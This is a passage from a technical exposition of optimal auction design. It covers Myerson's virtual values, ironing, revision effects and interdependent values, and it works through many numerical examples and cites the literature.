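| 2 | 33.3 | 41.7 |
| 3 | 50 | 53.1 |

The best reserve is 50 in every row. Hartline explains that the reserve matters only when all the other bidders are below it, and the seller then faces the same trade-off as with one bidder. The best reserve does depend on what the good is worth to the seller. A seller who values it at 20 should sell only if the virtual value is at least 20, so the best reserve is 60.

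The table also shows that adding one bidder raises revenue more than setting the best reserve. Quint attributes the general result to Bulow and Paul Klemperer and proves it with virtual values. With a reserve, the seller gets the highest of the bidders' virtual values or zero, whichever is larger. An extra bidder replaces the zero with a random virtual value whose average is a_i. If a_i is not negative, the seller prefers the random amount, because the seller can ignore a low draw and benefit from a high one. The proof assumes regularity and that all bidders' values have the same distribution. Under these conditions, attracting bidders probably deserves more effort than fine-tuning the rules.

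The optimal auction also requires a seller who can turn down a profitable sale. In a quarter of the two-bidder cases, the seller keeps a good that is worthless to the seller but that both bidders want. Bulow and Roberts note that the analysis assumes the seller can promise not to hold another auction. If bidders expected a second auction with a lower reserve, some would wait for it.

### Passing over the highest value

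If the bidders' distributions differ, the bidder with the highest value may not have the highest virtual value. Bulow and Roberts give an example with two bidders, A and B. A's type is uniform on 0 to 10, and B's is uniform on 10 to 30. In an ordinary ascending auction, B always wins and pays the price at which A drops out, which averages 5. A minimum bid of 15 raises expected revenue to 11.25, even though B then refuses to bid a quarter of the time.

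The virtual values are 2θ_A − 10 and 2θ_B − 30, so the reserve is 5 for A and 15 for B, and B must also outbid A by at least 10 to win. If A has type 8 and B has type 17, their virtual values are 6 and 4, so A gets the good although B values it more than twice as much. A pays 7, the type at which its virtual value would equal B's. Expected revenue under these rules is about 12.1.

The seller gains from the handicap when B's value is high. Against an A of type 8, a B of type 25 wins and pays 18, instead of the 8 it would pay in the ascending auction. If the seller dropped the handicap whenever B's type was 17, a B of type 25 would claim to be type 17. The handicap also requires a ban on resale, because otherwise A could win at 7 and sell to B at a profit.

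Virtual values are also useful for comparing the auctions that sellers actually run, which rarely have a separate handicap for each bidder. Quint looks at the cases in which a weaker bidder would win a first-price auction but lose a second-price one. The seller does better with the auction whose winner has the higher average virtual value in those cases, and neither format is always better.

### Ironing a virtual value that falls

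Now suppose that low types are much more common. The density is 0.016 between 0 and 50 and 0.004 between 50 and 100, so a bidder's type is below 50 four times out of five. Below 50, the virtual value is

θ − (1 − 0.016θ)/0.016 = 2θ − 62.5,

and above 50 it is

θ − 0.004(100 − θ)/0.004 = 2θ − 100.

The virtual value rises to 37.5 just below 50, drops to 0 at 50, and then rises to 100. Serving a type just below 50 costs the seller little rent per sale, because such types are common and higher types are rare. Types just above 50 are a quarter as common, so the rent per sale is four times as large.

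If the seller ranked bidders by these virtual values, a bidder of type 45 (virtual value 27.5) would beat one of type 60 (virtual value 20). The higher type would then win less often than the lower one, and no payment rule can make that incentive compatible. The seller would like to favour types just below 50 over types just above, but it can at most treat them alike. Ironing determines which types to treat alike and where to rank them.

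It helps to begin with a single buyer and three possible prices.

| Price | Probability of sale | Expected revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 43.75 | 0.30 | 13.125 |
| 50 | 0.20 | 10 |
| 62.5 | 0.15 | 9.375 |

If the seller wants to sell with probability 0.20, it can charge 50 and earn 10. If it instead charges 43.75 with probability 1/3 and 62.5 otherwise, it still sells with probability 0.20 but earns 10.625 on average. The revenue curve lies below the straight line joining its points at these two prices, and randomizing between them earns the revenue on the line. The line's slope is (13.125 − 9.375)/(0.30 − 0.15) = 25, which becomes the virtual value of every type between 43.75 and 62.5.

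Myerson does the same with the curve upside down. He replaces each type with its rank q = F_i(θ), which runs from 0 to 1, and adds up the virtual values from the lowest rank to q to get a total, H(q). In the example, H is −13.125 at rank 0.70, −10 at rank 0.80 and −9.375 at rank 0.85. These are the revenues in the table with the sign reversed, because the lowest type is 0. He then finds the highest convex function that never rises above H. It equals H except between ranks 0.70 and 0.85, where it is a straight line passing through −10.625 at rank 0.80. Its slope at a type's rank is that type's ironed virtual value, which is 2θ − 62.5 for types up to 43.75, 25 for types from there to 62.5, and 2θ − 100 for higher types.

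A quicker way to find the flat stretch, used by Skreta (2007) in *Optimal Auctions with General Distributions*, is to look directly for a level that equals the average of the original virtual values across the stretch, weighted by density. If the level is c, the stretch begins where 2θ − 62.5 = c, which is (37.5 − c)/2 below 50, and ends where 2θ − 100 = c, which is c/2 above 50. The original virtual values exceed c on the left by a total of 0.016 times the square of the first distance, and fall below c on the right by a total of 0.004 times the square of the second. Because c is the average, these amounts must be equal, so the second distance is twice the first. This gives c/2 = 37.5 − c, so c = 25.

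The flat stretch extends well beyond the drop and includes types on both sides whose virtual values were rising. A lone seller's pricing problem shows why. If the seller values the good at 25, a price of 43.75 yields a profit of 18.75 × 0.30 = 5.625, and a price of 62.5 yields the same profit, 37.5 × 0.15 = 5.625. A price of 50 yields only 5. A seller with a lower value would charge less than 43.75, and one with a higher value more than 62.5, so no seller would choose a price between the two.

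#### Why ironing loses no revenue

Brown University's *Non-regular Distributions & Ironing* (2025) proves that replacing the virtual values does not change the best revenue achievable. The argument is easiest to follow with posted prices. For a single bidder, any monotone allocation rule amounts to a randomly drawn price. In the second-price auction, for example, the price is the rival's report. The bidder's expected payment is then an average of points on the revenue curve.

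The ironed curve is never below the original, so using it can only overstate a monotone rule's revenue. The revenue is exact if the rule treats all types on the flat stretch alike, because such a rule never draws a price strictly between 43.75 and 62.5, and the two curves coincide at all other prices. The rule that maximises the ironed virtual value treats these types alike. Its actual revenue therefore equals the maximum revenue calculated from the ironed curve, so no other monotone rule can earn more.

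#### The auction with ironed virtual values

With two bidders from this distribution, the reserve is 31.25, where 2θ − 62.5 reaches zero. If both bidders are on the flat stretch, for example with types 45 and 60, they tie, and the seller can toss a coin. The winner pays 43.75, the lowest report that would have tied. A bidder of type 80 who faces a rival on the stretch wins outright. As its report rises, its chance of winning jumps from 0 to 1/2 at 43.75 and from 1/2 to 1 at 62.5, so by the payment identity it pays half of each threshold, a total of 53.125.

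A second-price auction with the same reserve would earn expected revenue of about 26.54. The coin toss raises this only to about 26.60, because both bidders are on the flat stretch only 2.25% of the time. Bulow and Roberts observe that, instead of tossing a coin, the seller could always break ties in favour of the bidder whose name comes first in the alphabet. This would change the critical reports and therefore the payments, but not expected revenue.

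Myerson's 1981 theorem assumes that the density is continuous and positive, so it does not strictly cover this example, where the density jumps at 50. The jump causes no problem, because the total H is still continuous and replacing the jump with a steep slope between 49.9 and 50.1 would give nearly the same flat stretch. Bulow and Roberts illustrate ironing with a demand curve that has a similar kink.

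Distributions with gaps, or with a positive probability on a single value, are harder to handle because the density is zero or undefined at some types. The fraction (1 − F_i)/f_i is then undefined at those types, and ranks no longer correspond one to one with types. Skreta extends ironing to these cases, and *Optimal auction with a general distribution* (Svaiter and Monteiro, 2008) defines a generalised virtual value that requires no density.

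Lobel and colleagues needed this more general theory for sellers who use machine learning to predict what a buyer will pay. In their simplest model, the prediction is either right or an unrelated draw from the same distribution as the buyer's value. After seeing a prediction, the seller puts a positive probability on that exact value, so the virtual value needs ironing even if the original distribution was regular. Suppose the buyer's value is uniform on 0 to 100 and the prediction is right half the time. If the prediction is 80, the seller should charge 80, which sells with probability 0.6 and earns 48 on average. If the prediction is 10, charging 10 earns only 9.5 on average. The seller does better to ignore the prediction and charge 50, which earns 12.5 on average, all from cases where the prediction is wrong.

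### If the seller has the wrong distribution

The seller needs the density to compute virtual values and so to choose the allocation rule. Once the rule is chosen, the ex post payment identity determines each payment from the rule and the reports, without using the density. Myerson concludes that bidders will still participate and report honestly if the seller has the distribution wrong. The error leads the seller to choose the wrong reserve or handicap, but a bidder still cannot change the resulting critical report by lying.

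The revenue lost depends on the size of the mistake. Suppose the seller sets a reserve of 50, believing that types are uniform on 0 to 100, when they are actually uniform on 0 to 80. The best reserve would be 40, which earns 33.3 from two bidders. The reserve of 50 earns 31.9, still well above the 26.7 earned with no reserve. But if types are actually uniform on 0 to 50, the seller never makes a sale and would have earned 16.7 with no reserve.

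When the distribution is uncertain, ironing makes it harder to determine how much revenue a seller is guaranteed, because ironing makes payments depend on how many bidders tie. In the irregular example, the bidder of type 80 pays 53.125 with one rival on the flat stretch and 56.25 with two. *Robust Mechanism Design with Anonymous Information* (2026) gives an example in which a second-price auction with a reserve, rather than Myerson's auction, guarantees the most revenue.

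If the seller assumes the wrong distribution of types, honest reporting remains optimal only if the seller charges the ex post payments. The rule under which the winner pays half of its own report gives the right average payments only when the rival's type is uniform on 0 to 100. If the rival's type is actually uniform on 0 to 50, a bidder of type 80 who knows this can report 50, win every time and pay 25, instead of the 40 it would pay if it reported honestly.

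## Myerson's own extension: values revised by other bidders' estimates

So far each bidder's value has depended only on that bidder's own type. In his 1981 paper, Myerson also lets bidders revise their values after learning the other bidders' estimates, and he accounts for these revisions in the payment identity and the optimal auction. The information rent stays the same, but the payment and the ranking of bidders both change.

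### Taste, quality and the revision effect

Myerson allows for both preference uncertainty and quality uncertainty, a distinction he credits to Paul Milgrom. A rival's low estimate of a painting gives a bidder reason to lower their own valuation only if it might reflect something the rival knows about the painting's quality, and not just the rival's taste.

The line depends partly on what a bidder plans to do with the object. Klemperer (2004), in *A Survey of Auction Theory*, notes that other people's liking for a painting affects its resale value and the prestige of owning it. A buyer who might resell the painting therefore has reason to revise their valuation even if the rival knows nothing about who painted it. The same formulas apply whatever the reason for the revision, because they use only its size.

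Myerson assumes that anyone who learns bidder j's estimate θ_j changes their own valuation by an amount e_j(θ_j), the revision effect. A bidder who learned all the estimates would value the good at

v_i(θ) = θ_i + Σ e_j(θ_j), summing over the other bidders.

The seller also revises its value for keeping the good, from θ_0 to v_0(θ) = θ_0 + Σ e_j(θ_j), where the sum now includes every bidder. Private values are the case where every revision effect is zero.

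Suppose that in the running example e_j(θ_j) = 0.5(θ_j − 50). A rival of type 60 then adds 5 to a bidder's valuation, and a rival of type 30 subtracts 10, so a bidder of type 80 values the good at 85 when facing the first rival and 70 when facing the second. The revision averages zero over the rival's possible types, so 80 is the bidder's best estimate before it learns anything about the rival. Myerson imposes this zero-average condition only so that θ_i can be read as an initial estimate, and none of his results depends on it.

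The extension still assumes independent types, which suits some kinds of quality uncertainty better than others. If two oil companies survey geologically unrelated parts of a tract, their estimates could be independent and both matter for its total value. But if both measure the same reservoir with some error, a high reading by one makes a high reading by the other more likely. Brooks and Du (2025), in *Informational Robustness in Mechanism Design*, write that there is still no satisfying theory of optimal mechanisms for values that are both interdependent and correlated.

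### Why the information rent does not change

Suppose bidder i has type θ_i but reports r, and the others report honestly. The lie changes who wins and what i pays, but it does not change what the good is worth to i, which depends on the true types. With the others' types fixed, that worth differs from what it would be to a bidder whose type really was r by

v_i(θ_i, θ_−i) − v_i(r, θ_−i) = θ_i − r.

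Types 80 and 79 revise their values by the same amount, so the revisions cancel and type 80 always values the good at exactly 1 more. Against a rival of type 60, the good is worth 85 to type 80 and 84 to type 79. Against a rival of type 30, it is worth 70 and 69.

The expected payoff from reporting r is therefore the honest payoff of type r plus (θ_i − r) X_i(r), and incentive compatibility requires

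U_i(θ_i) ≥ U_i(r) + (θ_i − r) X_i(r).

This is the inequality from the private-value case, so the rest of that derivation applies here too. A higher type must win at least as often as a lower one, and the information rent is still the area under X_i.

### What the winner pays

The payment is the benefit minus the rent, and the benefit now includes the revisions. The payment identity becomes

P_i(θ_i) = E[v_i(θ) x_i(θ)] − ∫ X_i(s) ds − U_i(a_i).

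For the ex post version, suppose that the seller does not use lotteries and sets the constant term to zero. A winner with critical report z_i has a benefit of v_i(θ) and a rent of θ_i − z_i, so it pays

z_i + Σ e_j(θ_j) = v_i(z_i, θ_−i), again summing over the other bidders.

This is what the good would have been worth to the winner if its type had equaled its critical report. With private values, that is just the critical report.

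If the higher type always wins, a bidder of type 80 who faces a rival of type 60 has a critical report of 60 and pays 60 + 5 = 65. The bidder's profit is 85 − 65 = 20. Under private values the profit would also be 20, because the bidder would pay 60 for a good worth 80. The rival's report affects the price in two ways, by setting the critical report and by changing what the good is worth.

Although the revisions average zero, they lower what type 80 pays on average. Type 80 wins only against types below 80, which average 40 and so revise its value by −5 on average. When it wins, the good is worth 75 to it on average, not 80. A bidder who overlooks this bad news, known as the winner's curse, may pay more than the good is worth. In a truthful mechanism, the seller corrects for this on the bidder's behalf. Type 80 pays an average of 35 when it wins and 28 overall, compared with 40 and 32 under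 private values.

In an ordinary auction, bidders have to make the correction themselves. Revenue equivalence still holds with common-value components, as Klemperer notes, provided the bidders' signals are independent. In a first-price auction where the higher type wins, type 80 must therefore bid 35 instead of 40. In a second-price auction, a bidder bids what the good would be worth if the rival's type were equal to its own, which is 1.5θ − 25. A rival of type 60 thus bids 65, the price found above. (The lowest types would bid less than zero. Two bidders of type 0 would each revise their valuation to −25, as they might for land with a costly clean-up obligation.)

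### The seller's side of the priority index

The seller's payoff is the sum of the payments, plus v_0(θ) if it keeps the good. Selling to bidder i instead of keeping the good creates a gain of v_i(θ) − v_0(θ), of which the bidder keeps some as rent. The other bidders' revision effects appear in both valuations and cancel. Bidder i's own revision effect appears only in the seller's, so

v_i(θ) − v_0(θ) = θ_i − θ_0 − e_i(θ_i).

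The average rent takes the same form as before, since the revisions do not affect it. Subtracting it gives the seller's net gain from a sale to i, which is ψ_i(θ_i) − θ_0, where

ψ_i(θ_i) = θ_i − e_i(θ_i) − (1 − F_i(θ_i))/f_i(θ_i).

This is the priority index. If each bidder's index rises with that bidder's type, the optimal auction gives the good to the bidder with the highest index, provided that index is above θ_0.

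The term −e_i appears because the seller also learns from bidder i's estimate. It is not a second information rent and has nothing to do with bidders' incentives. A bidder of type 90 raises everyone else's value for the good, including the seller's, by 20. If the rival has type 60 and θ_0 is zero, the good is worth 95 to the bidder and 25 to the seller. If the rival has type 30, it is worth 80 to the bidder and 10 to the seller. The gain from trade is 70 in both cases, rather than 90, because the bidder's estimate adds 20 to the seller's value from keeping the good.

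In the running example, the index is

θ_i − 0.5(θ_i − 50) − (100 − θ_i) = 1.5(θ_i − 50).

The virtual value rises with the type and is zero at 50, so a seller with an initial value of 0 requires a report of at least 50, the same as with private values. The minimum is unchanged partly because the revision effect happens to be zero at 50. A seller with an initial value of 20 would require at least 63.3, up from 60 with private values.

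With types 80 and 60, the critical report is 60 and the winner pays 65, as before. With types 80 and 30, the reserve sets the critical report at 50, so the winner pays 50 − 10 = 40 for a good worth 70 to it. The lowest acceptable report is always 50, but the corresponding price depends on the rival's type and falls to 25 if that type is 0.

Regularity now restricts the revision effects as well as the distribution. If e_j were k(θ_j − 50), the index would be (2 − k)(θ_i − 50), which falls as the type rises if k is greater than 2. Higher types would then have lower priority, even though the uniform distribution is regular with private values. Myerson's ironing procedure also covers this case, flattening the index to zero for every type, so the seller gains nothing by using the reports to choose a winner.

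### A seller whose own value stays fixed

Some sellers have no use for the good whatever its quality. Suppose the seller's value stays at 0 regardless of what the bidders report, while the bidders still revise as before. The gain from selling to bidder i is now all of v_i(θ), and the other bidders' revisions no longer cancel. The seller should sell to i only if

θ_i + Σ e_j(θ_j) − (1 − F_i(θ_i))/f_i(θ_i)

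is positive and higher than the same expression for any other bidder. This expression equals ψ_i(θ_i) plus the revision effects of all the bidders, i included. That sum is the same for every bidder, so the ranking of bidders doesn't change. The term −e_i still matters in comparing them, because i's good news raises every rival's valuation but not i's own. Only the decision whether to sell at all is different.

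With two bidders, the expression is 2θ_i + 0.5θ_j − 125, which is positive when θ_i is above 62.5 − 0.25θ_j. The lowest acceptable report now falls as the rival's type rises, from 62.5 against a rival of type 0 to 55 against a rival of type 30. Once the rival's type reaches 50, any report that beats the rival's also meets the reserve, so the reserve no longer matters.

The table shows what a winner of type 80 pays.

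| Rival's type | Value to the winner, with revisions | Payment with private values | Payment if the seller also revises | Payment if the seller's value stays at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55 | 50 | 25 | 37.5 |
| 30 | 70 | 50 | 40 | 45 |
| 50 | 80 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 60 | 85 | 60 | 65 | 65 |

The price of 45 is the monopoly price for the remaining bidder. Once the seller knows that the rival has type 30, that bidder's value is uniform on −10 to 90, and the best price is half of 90. If the seller also revises its own value, bad news from the bidders lowers what the good is worth to the seller, who then accepts 40.

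A seller can implement the moving reserve with an ascending auction followed by a final offer. In the example, a rival of type 30 drops out when the price reaches 20, which is what the good would be worth if both bidders had type 30. The seller infers the rival's type from this price and offers the good to the remaining bidder for 45. *Auctions Versus Negotiations* (Bulow and Klemperer, 1996) shows that, under fairly general conditions, this procedure is optimal when signals are independent, and that the final offer generally depends on the prices at which the other bidders dropped out. A seller who must announce a reserve before the auction therefore usually earns less in expectation, but the difference is small in this example. For a seller whose value stays at 0, letting the reserve report move with the rival's type raises expected revenue only from 37.5 to about 38.0.

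### If the seller misjudges the revision effects

The ex post payments keep bidders honest even if the seller has the wrong distribution of types, but the payments depend on the revision effects. Myerson warns that if the seller gets these effects wrong, bidders may gain by lying.

Suppose the seller uses e_j = 0.5(θ_j − 50) and a reserve report of 50, but values are actually private. An honest bidder of type 80 who meets a rival of type 76 wins and pays 89 for a good worth 80. It would do better to report 70 and lose to every rival above that, since beating any of them would cost more than 80. A bidder of type 40 gains by overreporting. If it reports 50, it wins half the time at an average price of 37.5, whereas an honest report never wins. Bidders also misreport if the seller ignores revision effects that do exist and runs a second-price auction with a reserve of 50. A bidder of type 70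 then does best to report 90. Against a rival of type 80, it pays 80 for a good worth 85.

The seller therefore has to know how much bidders would revise their values if they learned one another's estimates. This is probably harder to find out than how the estimates are distributed, because past bids may show the distribution fairly directly but show the revisions only through the bidders' strategies.

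Even with the right revision effects, reporting honestly is safe only if the other bidders also report honestly, as in the oil lease. If a rival of type 30 reports 75, an honest winner of type 80 pays 87.5 for a good worth 70.

### What an additive revision leaves out

The additive form includes goods worth the same to everyone. If e_j(θ_j) = θ_j − 50, both bidders in the running example value the good at θ_1 + θ_2 − 50. But this is a special kind of common value, in which each estimate adds a separate amount.

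Border (2008), in *Preliminary notes on auction design*, leaves out revision effects partly because common-value models do not generally have additive revisions, so Myerson's model may be less general than it looks. He also finds that the extra term has little other effect on the analysis. That holds for the information rent, but the term does change the price and, if the seller also revises their value, the priority index.

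*Ex-post implementation with interdependent values* (2021) uses an example in which the good's common value is the highest of all the bidders' signals. Additive revisions cannot represent this value. If a rival's signal rises from 60 to 70, the good's value rises by 10 when your own signal is 50 but does not change when your signal is 80, so no single revision effect e_j can describe both cases.

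Myerson's definitions of honest reporting and voluntary participation allow for any such valuation. He needs additivity only to solve for the optimal auction, starting with the step where the revisions cancel. Additivity fails when the good's value is the highest signal. A rise in a bidder's own signal from 70 to 80 then adds 10 to the value if the rival's signal is 60 and nothing if it is 90, so the bidder's rent depends on which rivals it beats as well as how often it wins.

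## Values that depend on everyone's signals

When revisions are not additive, the effect of a bidder's type on their own value can depend on their rivals' types. The standard model, which Paul Milgrom and Robert Weber introduced in 1982, allows for this by giving each bidder a value function v_i(θ) that depends on every bidder's type. Economists usually call these types signals, because a bidder's own type no longer determines their value by itself. The seller knows the value functions but not the signals.

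The payment identity still holds, but each increase in a bidder's signal now adds to the information rent in proportion to how much that increase raises the bidder's value.

### Why honesty is no longer a dominant strategy

With private values, an ex post incentive-compatible auction makes honesty a dominant strategy, meaning it is best whatever the others report. Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen show what would be lost by requiring this guarantee when values depend on others' signals, using an example in which v_1 = θ_1θ_2, v_2 = 0 and each signal is 0 or 1. For instance, a chemical compound might be worth 1 to firm 1 if two tests both succeeded, and nothing otherwise. Firm 1 knows the result of one test, and firm 2, which has no use for the compound, knows the result of the other.

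If both firms report success, the seller would like to charge firm 1 for the compound. But if firm 2 reports success when its test failed, firm 1 pays for something worthless by honestly reporting its own success, so it would rather report failure. Honesty is dominant for firm 1 only if the price is zero, and an auction without lotteries then earns nothing. Ex post incentive compatibility only requires honesty to be best when firm 2 is honest too, so the seller can charge the full 1.

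In an ex post mechanism, bidders don't need to know how the others' signals are distributed. Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen point out that this advantage is smaller in the oil lease, where a company's value function is the expected worth of the oil given everybody's test results. The company can't calculate that expectation without knowing how test results are distributed.

### The identity for a general value function

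Fix the other bidders' signals at θ_−i, and let u_i(θ_i) be bidder i's payoff from reporting honestly. A bidder with signal θ_i who reports r wins as often as an honest bidder with signal r and pays the same, but the good is worth v_i(θ_i, θ_−i) instead of v_i(r, θ_−i). Ex post incentive compatibility therefore requires

u_i(θ_i) ≥ u_i(r) + [v_i(θ_i, θ_−i) − v_i(r, θ_−i)] x_i(r, θ_−i).

This is the inequality from the private-value case, with a difference in values replacing the difference in types. Narrowing the steps between signals gives the rent as before, and subtracting the rent from the benefit gives the ex post payment identity:

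p_i(θ) = x_i(θ) v_i(θ) − ∫ x_i(s, θ_−i) (∂v_i/∂θ_i)(s, θ_−i) ds − u_i(a_i), with s running from a_i to θ_i.

The constant term may depend on the other bidders' signals but not on bidder i's own. If the auction uses no lotteries and the constant term is zero, a winner with critical report z_i again pays v_i(z_i, θ_−i), its value at the critical report.

Suppose two bidders have values v_i = θ_i(1 + θ_j/100), so their signals reinforce each other, and the bidder with the higher signal wins. A bidder with signal 80 who faces a rival with signal 60 gets a good worth 80 × 1.6 = 128 and pays 60 × 1.6 = 96. The winner's rent is 32, compared with 20 under private values, because each unit of the winner's own signal is worth 1.6 rather than 1.

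Unlike Myerson's interim argument, this derivation doesn't require independent signals, because it holds the rivals' signals fixed and so doesn't depend on the bidder's beliefs about them.

Swapping θ_i and r in the inequality and adding the two versions shows that monotonicity now applies to values, so a bidder must win at least as often when its signal makes the good worth more to it. If a higher signal always means a higher value, this is the same as the old condition. *Complexity of Auctions with Interdependence* (Loiseau, Mauras and Xu, 2026) extends the result to signals with no natural order, such as a description of a house that appeals to some buyers and puts off others. The seller can then rank a bidder's possible signals by the value they imply. *Ex-post implementation with interdependent values* shows that if a bidder's signal doesn't affect its value over some range, the bidder's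 chance of winning can go up or down within that range.

### Conditional virtual values

The marginal-revenue calculation for a lone buyer carries over if we keep the rivals' signals fixed. A seller who sells whenever i's signal is at least t can charge v_i(t, θ_−i), so each unit by which t falls now cuts the price for higher signals by ∂v_i/∂θ_i instead of by 1. The virtual value becomes

φ_i(θ) = v_i(θ) − [(1 − F_i(θ_i | θ_−i))/f_i(θ_i | θ_−i)] ∂v_i/∂θ_i,

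where F_i and f_i now describe bidder i's signal given the others' signals. This is the conditional virtual value. The expected revenue of any ex post incentive-compatible auction equals the winner's expected conditional virtual value, minus the constant terms.

Bergemann, Brooks and Morris (2020) report in *Countering the winner's curse* that Jeremy Bulow and Paul Klemperer derived the formula for independent signals in 1996. Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen showed in 2013 that the formula also covers correlated signals if the seller accepts ex post constraints. Later papers usually cite the 2016 version of their work for the payment identity and the monotonicity condition.

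Take v_i = θ_i + 0.5θ_j, with independent signals uniform on 0 to 100. (This is the additive example used for Myerson's revision effects, with every value raised by 25.) The derivative is 1, so

φ_i = θ_i + 0.5θ_j − (100 − θ_i) = 2θ_i + 0.5θ_j − 100.

If the signals are 80 and 20, the good is worth 90 to bidder 1 and 60 to bidder 2, and their virtual values are 70 and −20. Bidder 1 would outrank bidder 2 with any report above 20, but its virtual value is positive only if it reports above 45, so its critical report is 45. It pays 45 + 10 = 55 and keeps a rent of 35. A seller who only wanted the good to go to the bidder with the higher value would set the critical report at 20, charge 30 and leave bidder 1 a rent of 60.

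Now suppose the signals are correlated, and a rival's signal of 20 means bidder 1's signal is uniform on 0 to 90. The virtual value becomes 2θ_1 + 10 − 90, so the critical report falls to 40 and the price to 50. Correlation changes which critical report the seller prefers, but the same payment identity still determines the price for each critical report.

Because a bidder's rent depends on ∂v_i/∂θ_i, the seller can do better by favouring a bidder whose signal has little effect on the value. Suppose the good is worth θ_1 + 0.5θ_2 to both bidders. A sale to bidder 1 costs the seller a rent of 100 − θ_1, and a sale to bidder 2 costs only 0.5(100 − θ_2). If the signals are 60 and 40, the good is worth 80 and the two rents are 40 and 30, so the seller should choose bidder 2. Bidder 2 would have won with any signal above 20, and pays what the good would be worth at that signal, 60 + 0.5 × 20 =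 70.

*Approximate Revenue Maximization in Interdependent Value Settings* (Chawla, Fu and Karlin, 2018) gives an extreme case. The good is worth θ_1, bidder 1's signal, to bidder 1 and θ_1 − 1 to bidder 2, whose own signal is irrelevant. If θ_1 is uniform on 0 to 100, selling to bidder 1 earns at most 25 on average. Selling to bidder 2 for θ_1 − 1 earns about 49, and bidder 1 has no reason to lie because they never win or pay. The paper builds on this idea with an auction that excludes some bidders at random but still uses their signals to set prices. Under certain conditions on the value functions, this auction earns at least a constant fraction of the best possible revenue for any distribution of signals.

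### When the seller can sell to the highest virtual value

With independent private values, regularity is enough to make selling to the bidder with the highest virtual value incentive compatible. Here, bidder i's signal also affects the other bidders' virtual values, and a higher signal may raise theirs faster than bidder i's own. Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen give conditions that prevent this.

With correlated private values, the required assumptions are regularity and affiliation. Affiliation is a form of positive correlation in which high signals for some bidders make high signals for the others more likely. If bidder i's signal rises, the seller therefore expects higher signals from bidder j. The seller must then give up more rent to sell to a given type of j, so j's virtual value falls while i's rises.

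When values are interdependent, bidder i's signal also raises what the good is worth to j, so the conditions must be stricter. Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen assume symmetric bidders with affiliated signals, and three further conditions that they take from a 2000 paper by Lopomo:

- The ratio (1 − F_i)/f_i falls as the bidder's signal rises.
- A bidder with a higher signal has a higher value.
- A bidder with a higher signal has a value that is no more sensitive to its own signal than a lower-signal bidder's value is to theirs.

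Under these conditions, the bidder with the highest signal has the highest virtual value, and an ascending auction with a final offer to the last remaining bidder is the best ex post auction, even if the signals are correlated. The examples with v_i = θ_i + 0.5θ_j and v_i = θ_i(1 + θ_j/100) both meet the conditions.

If the good goes to the bidder with the highest virtual value, a bidder can lose by having a higher signal. Suppose that the good is worth θ_1 + θ_2 to both bidders and that signals start at 1 and exceed s with probability 1/s². The distribution is regular, but (1 − F_i)/f_i is θ_i/2, which rises with the signal, so bidder i's virtual value is θ_i/2 + θ_j. If bidder 1's signal is 4 and bidder 2's is 6, their virtual values are 8 and 7, and bidder 1 wins. If bidder 1's signal were 7 instead, the virtual values would be 9.5 and 10, and bidder 1 would lose.

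Ironing doesn't repair this problem, because each bidder's virtual value already rises with its own signal. *Ex-post implementation with interdependent values* states that selling to the highest ironed virtual value is optimal whenever each bidder's value strictly increases in its own signal. The example contradicts that, even if signals are capped at 100. Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen also find that when virtual values need ironing, the resulting auction may earn less than the revenue calculated from the ironed values.

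In *Beyond Independent Values*, Sheng and Guo (2026) apply the easier case of correlated private values to advertisers competing for a sponsored slot in a chatbot's answer. The advertisers see the same conversation, so their values tend to rise and fall together. In one example, a rival's bid of 61 cents raises the seller's estimate of an advertiser's value from 45 to 64.7 cents and reduces the standard deviation from 13 to 9.3. Sheng and Guo model the values as jointly normal and allow only affiliated distributions, so the auction stays truthful even if the seller estimates the distribution badly.

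Sheng and Guo tested the auction with language models bidding on behalf of brands. It earned 9.2% more than Myerson's auction run as if values were independent, and 6.2% more than a second-price auction with a tuned reserve. The gain over Myerson's auction disappeared when they removed the correlation from the data, and it was 4.5% on real search queries. The gain also depended on the instructions given to the bidding models. Models asked to judge the conversation made strongly correlated bids, while models told to calculate a bid did not.

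### Single crossing

Even a seller who doesn't care about revenue may be unable to give the good to the bidder who values it most. Suppose v_1 = 1 + θ_1 and v_2 = Hθ_1, where bidder 1's signal θ_1 is 0 or 1 and H is a large number. If θ_1 = 0, the good is worth 1 to bidder 1 and nothing to bidder 2. If θ_1 = 1, it is worth 2 to bidder 1 and H to bidder 2. The efficient allocation therefore gives the good to bidder 1 only when θ_1 = 0.

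No payments can support this. Bidder 1 must pay at least 2 more when it reports 0 and wins than when it reports 1 and loses, or it would report 0 when its signal is 1. It must also pay at most 1 more, or it would report 1 when its signal is 0.

The single-crossing condition rules out such cases. It requires each signal to affect its owner's value at least as much as anyone else's:

∂v_i/∂θ_i ≥ ∂v_j/∂θ_i for every other bidder j.

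If bidder i has the highest value, it then keeps the highest value as its signal rises, so the efficient allocation is monotone.

Eden, Feldman and colleagues (2018), in *Interdependent Values without Single-Crossing*, take an example from Partha Dasgupta and Eric Maskin in which oil sells for 4 a unit. Firm 1 has a fixed drilling cost of 1 and a cost of 2 per unit, and firm 2 has a fixed cost of 2 and a cost of 1 per unit. A field of θ_1 units is worth 2θ_1 − 1 to firm 1 and 3θ_1 − 2 to firm 2, so firm 2 should get any field larger than one unit. If only firm 1 has tested the field, single crossing fails, because each additional unit it finds raises firm 2's value by 3 and its own by only 2. With the same costs, single crossing would hold if only firm 2 had tested the field.

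The condition always holds when good news for one bidder is bad news for the others. For example, a survey that suggests oil under a tract is good news for an oil company and bad news for a gas company. If bidders report their signals directly, a mechanism can sell to the bidder with the highest value in this case, but an ascending auction may not. In *Winner's bliss*, Echenique and Ho (2026) study this case and prove that the ascending auction has an efficient equilibrium if an equal rise in all signals would raise every bidder's value and if values at the top signals all exceed values at the bottom ones.

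In one of their examples, this condition fails. The values are v_1 = 2 + θ_1 − 2θ_2 and v_2 = 2 + θ_2 − 2θ_1, and the signals are 0.5 and 0.7. Each bidder plans to stay in until the price reaches 2 − θ_i, which is what the good would be worth to it if its rival had the same signal. The bidder with signal 0.7 drops out at 1.3, and the other wins at that price a good worth only 1.1 to it. In a direct mechanism, the bidder with signal 0.7 would win a good worth 1.7 to it and pay 1.5.

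Echenique and Ho also compare revenue across auction formats. With symmetric bidders and independent signals, the usual formats earn the same revenue. With affiliated signals, the ascending auction earns no more than the sealed-bid second-price auction, which reverses Milgrom and Weber's ranking. In the sealed-bid auction, the losing bidder who sets the price bids as if the highest rival signal equaled its own. The winner's signal is higher than that, so the remaining signals also tend to be higher than the bidder assumed, which implies a lower value for the good. In an ascending auction, the bidder learns those signals as others drop out, so it tends to stop at a lower price.

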